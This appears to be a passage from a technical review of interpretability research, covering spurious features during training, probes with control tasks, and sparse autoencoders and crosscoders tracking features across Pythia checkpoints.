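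A last-layer refit can also understate what a network contains. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) trained a small attention module on a convolutional network's frozen features, which outperformed a last-layer refit. Both methods improved when the hidden layers had been trained with a loss designed to produce better features, so the frozen features were also limiting them. Yunis reports that the strongest singular directions of networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images respond to the vehicles, even though the networks' predictions don't depend on them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor refit result, because a network may respond to the vehicles without separating cars from trucks well.

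### The two features during training

Qiu and colleagues tracked both features by refitting the readout at successive checkpoints, once to predict the target feature and once to predict the spurious one. In one task, the target was a product of ten input coordinates, and the spurious feature was a product of four others that agreed with it 90 per cent of the time. The spurious feature appeared first and remained readable after the network had learned the target. The two features occupied largely separate groups of neurons, and refitting the readout on balanced data worked by reducing its weights on the spurious group relative to the target group. When the features agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the target.

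The order is less clear when the two features are similarly difficult. With staircase functions, both developed at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which treat the examples that a partly trained network gets wrong as the minority group. On the staircase task, the early errors matched that group poorly, and giving those examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

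The choice of optimiser can affect whether a network keeps a spurious feature. In an experiment on a similar task, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent learned the spurious feature early and kept it while gradually learning some of the target. A network trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, also learned the spurious feature early but soon lost it as it learned the target.

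The amount of data may also affect which features a network relies on. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to compressing the labels, where a more complex rule improves the compression only if it accounts for enough examples. A larger dataset contains more exceptions to a simple shortcut, so the complex feature eventually compresses the labels better. Their networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

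On the standard benchmarks, Izmailov and colleagues found that refitted readouts came close to their best worst-group accuracy within five epochs of training and then stayed roughly level, even where the original readout was getting worse. This is unsurprising for Waterbirds, because the networks mostly had the bird features before training began. On CelebA, gender became harder to read from many networks' features during training, but their original readouts still did poorly on blond men.

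## Language models: tracking features when the true ones are unknown

Measuring an overlap requires a target direction, which nobody has for a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the properties that a good prediction depends on. Researchers can name plausible ones, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, but they can't say in advance which direction in the hidden activations should represent each one. They therefore estimate directions from the activations, either by labeling a property and fitting a probe for it at each checkpoint, or by training a second network to split the activations into features without labels. Either fitting procedure may contribute part of the result, so the scores need to be compared with controls.

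Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, from training step 0 to step 143,000.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe for parts of speech can score well by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without detecting anything about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this memorisation with a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "walk" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

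Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method scored 74 per cent on a control task and 94 per cent on the real one, although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little. If the activations identify each word, they contain the information needed to look up any label attached to that word. Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between the two scores, therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the real task itself.

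In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fitted probes and control probes for 12 properties, ranging from word frequency to named entities, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They also measured how sensitive the loss was to each property, using an AGOP built from the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden activations. They divided the share of this AGOP inside each probe's subspace by its chance level, and defined Concept Energy as the log₂ ratio of the probe's result to the control's. If the two subspaces have the same dimension and capture 6 and 3 per cent of the AGOP, Concept Energy is log₂(6/3) = 1.

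For most properties, Concept Energy peaked before selectivity rose fastest, but this result depended on how Wang and colleagues dated the peak. The table shows how many properties had a Concept Energy peak before, at about the same time as, or after the fastest rise in selectivity.

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
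| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total area under the curve | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45 per cent of the curves had more than one peak, so choosing the first peak favours an early date. The result is therefore at most suggestive evidence that the loss becomes sensitive to a property before a probe can detect it.

### Readable before the model can say it

A feature can be readable from a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't behave correctly. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia-6.9B could continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". At training step 512, a probe on the last hidden state identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between the two verbs was at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed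 near chance, so the information came from the model's processing.

The model scores each token by the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's row of the readout, so it chooses "are" over "is" when

h·(w_are − w_is) > 0

The probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but the model can use only the difference between these two rows. He et al. applied the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best did no better than chance. An immature readout is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and the hidden representation may also have had to turn towards directions a readout could use.

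When a language model starts to answer correctly can depend on how fast its readout learns, as well as on its features. He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters, changing only the readout's learning rate. They compared how accurately a probe and the model itself predicted how common the next token was. The early gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats (the unit of a cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms). They ran each setting only once. The readout also held 42 per cent of the parameters, against about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

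### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder proposes features without labels, on the assumption that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. It processes an activation vector x in two stages:

1. An encoder computes one number f_i for each of n latents, the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary: f = ReLU(Wx + b). There are usually many more latents than dimensions in x.
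2. A decoder gives each latent its own direction d_i and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_n d_n + c, where c is a constant vector.

Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + … + f_n)

The second term keeps most latents at zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest values and discard the rest.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and three true features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the code (0, 2, 0) reconstructs the activation exactly. So does (5, 7, 5), because the three directions add up to zero. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first code and 17λ for the second, so training pushes toward the first, which matches the true feature. With real activations, nobody knows whether the sparsest code also matches the true features.

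### Following one feature through many checkpoints

If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, latent 500 in one has no connection with latent 500 in the next. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints. The same text goes through every checkpoint, and the encoder combines the activations from all of them into a single set of values f_i. Each checkpoint t has its own decoder directions d_i,t. The sparsity penalty sums f_i|d_i,t| over latents and checkpoints.

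If feature i is absent at checkpoint t, a non-zero d_i,t worsens the reconstruction and increases the penalty, so training shrinks d_i,t towards zero. The length |d_i,t| therefore measures the feature's strength at checkpoint t, and the cosine between d_i,s and d_i,t shows how much the feature's direction changed between checkpoints s and t.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using the middle layer of each. To check whether decoder length measures a feature's strength, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probes' error correlated with decoder length at −0.87 on average. This supports using length to measure how readable a feature is at each checkpoint, but the labels came from the crosscoder, so the result doesn't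 show that the model uses the feature.

Most features developed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random starting network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum possible for them, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66 per cent) come at step 1,000 or later.

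Feature directions also changed most around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that point was almost at right angles to its direction after it, as two unrelated directions would be. Afterwards, the directions turned slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their early orientation.

More complex features tended to form later, although the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features that another language model rated for complexity. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help predict whatever followed it last time, mostly appeared after step 10,000.

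The loss had already fallen a long way by step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that by then the model nearly matched the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and its loss was near the lowest value that those frequencies alone allow. This is the reverse of silent alignment, in which features form before the loss falls. Still, something useful had formed earlier, since the probe for subject number worked at step 512 in the same 6.9-billion-parameter model.

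### Linking features to grammar

Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the correct verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". They took the difference between the feature's activation on this phrase and on a version with a singular subject, then multiplied it by the gradient of the verb score with respect to the feature, averaged over several points between the two versions. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", which help the model connect the verb to the right noun.

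They then deleted either the top-ranked features or everything else. Across checkpoints, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance on agreement and two other simple tasks. This is stronger evidence than decoder length and accuracy rising together.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They defined a feature's indirect effect as how much deleting the feature changes the model's preference for the correct word, and approximated it with gradients. Each checkpoint's score is its share of the feature's total effect across the compared checkpoints, ignoring signs. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would score (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

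In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from about 50 per cent after 128 million tokens of training to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed roughly level until 286 billion. The features kept changing:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
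| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often responded to particular tokens and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, which trained on many languages, some detectors for single languages gave way to shared ones, mainly among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

These shares can be misleading. A feature that has an effect at one checkpoint and none at the others scores (1, 0, 0) however small the effect is, so Bayazit and colleagues considered only features with large effects. The shares also ignore the sign of an effect, so a feature that hurt performance early and helped later would look shared. The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look absent from a model that has it. In a comparison of Gemma 2 before and after chat training, standard crosscoders attributed some concepts to the chat model alone when both models contained them.

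He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B's readout weights. They used half of their agreement examples to choose eight features and the other half to test them. The test combined hidden states from step 1,000 with the crosscoder's version of the final readout. Deleting the eight features cut accuracy from 90.0 to 48.7 per cent, while deleting matched random features gave 93.1 per cent.

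### Can early features predict later ones, or later gains?

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features between checkpoints if they fired on the same text. About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after initialisation. A simple classifier using firing patterns at step 1,000 could distinguish a future member of this group from a non-member in about four out of five pairs.

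Deleting all the stable features together raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for similar but less stable features, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In Pythia-410M the difference was clear, at 0.52 against 0.14. The best predictors included how broadly a feature fired, and broad features may also be easier to match between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens, whereas Stecher and colleagues trained each autoencoder on only 256,000 activations, though they also ran a check with a larger budget.

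This predicts which features will last, but not which tasks the model will learn. Wang and colleagues came closer to predicting task learning with a probe for subject number in Pythia-410M. The probe's selectivity rose fastest at about step 300, and accuracy on a separate grammar benchmark rose fastest at about step 1,400. But a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb scored 85 per cent on the probe's data, so the early rise may partly reflect that word. The control task should correct for some of this. Studying one property in one model also can't show how often a feature appears without any later gain, and Howe's standard for forecasts would require that false-alarm rate.

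In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) kept only selected dictionary features at each checkpoint and ran the rest of the model on the result. Across seven models, preserving the predictions took substantially fewer features than reconstructing the activations. Counting the features in a dictionary could therefore overstate how many the model uses.

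### Readable features in untrained networks

A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders find readable features in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what each latent responded to, and each latent's score measured how well a model could use that description to recognise the tokens that activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

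Part of the reason is probably that a random network still receives the same vector every time the word "Tuesday" appears. A latent can respond to that vector alone, and "fires on Tuesday" is then an accurate description of the latent. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector at each occurrence of a word, the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the latent responds to one token and 4 bits if it responds equally to 16. It rose in the later layers of trained models, where more abstract features would be expected, but was generally lower in random models and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores cannot establish that autoencoders found what trained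 models learn, not that autoencoders missed it. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Crosscoders that include step 0 partly answer the objection because they contain their own untrained baseline. If a feature has almost no strength at step 0 and rises clearly at step 1,000, the random weights alone cannot explain it. They might explain features that are already strong at step 0, which Ge and colleagues found were the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M.

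The autoencoder itself may also learn very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained versions with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, such baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

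| Test | Fully trained | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by at most 37 degrees. If the starting directions are uniformly random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 latents typically begins with a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given true feature. Turning it by 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.67, so the baseline could score well without containing a close match for a typical feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may also train in something like the lazy regime, with directions staying near their starting values.

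### Testing the methods on invented features

Researchers can measure overlap with the true features if they choose those features themselves. They pick a set of directions, add up a few at random to make each artificial activation, and train an autoencoder on these activations. They then compare the autoencoder's decoder directions with the ones they picked.

The score depends on how learned directions are matched to true ones. One method finds each true direction's largest cosine with any learned direction and averages these values. Another pairs each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine. Suppose two true directions are at right angles, one learned direction lies halfway between them, and a second learned direction is at right angles to both. The first method gives 0.71, because both true directions match the same learned one.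 One-to-one pairing gives 0.35, which better reflects that the autoencoder has merged two features into one.

Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but matched only three features with a cosine above 0.8. A simpler type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features. Yet all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so this usual measure of success was a poor indicator of how many features they had found.

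*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some specific features occur only with more general ones. The paper measures how well each latent detects its closest true feature using F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore available in linear form, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it. The type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was poor at recovering features, and the type that recovered features best was poor at reconstruction.

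Tests probably disagree partly because they differ in how many features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports an algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each artificial activation combined only three of them.

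Nobody knows which of these settings most resembles a language model. The artificial features are single directions by design, unlike the circle that some models use to represent the days of the week. Failure on such data is a serious warning about a method, because the data fit its assumptions exactly. Success is weaker evidence that the features the method finds in Pythia are the ones the model uses. Testing that still requires deleting those features and measuring what changes.
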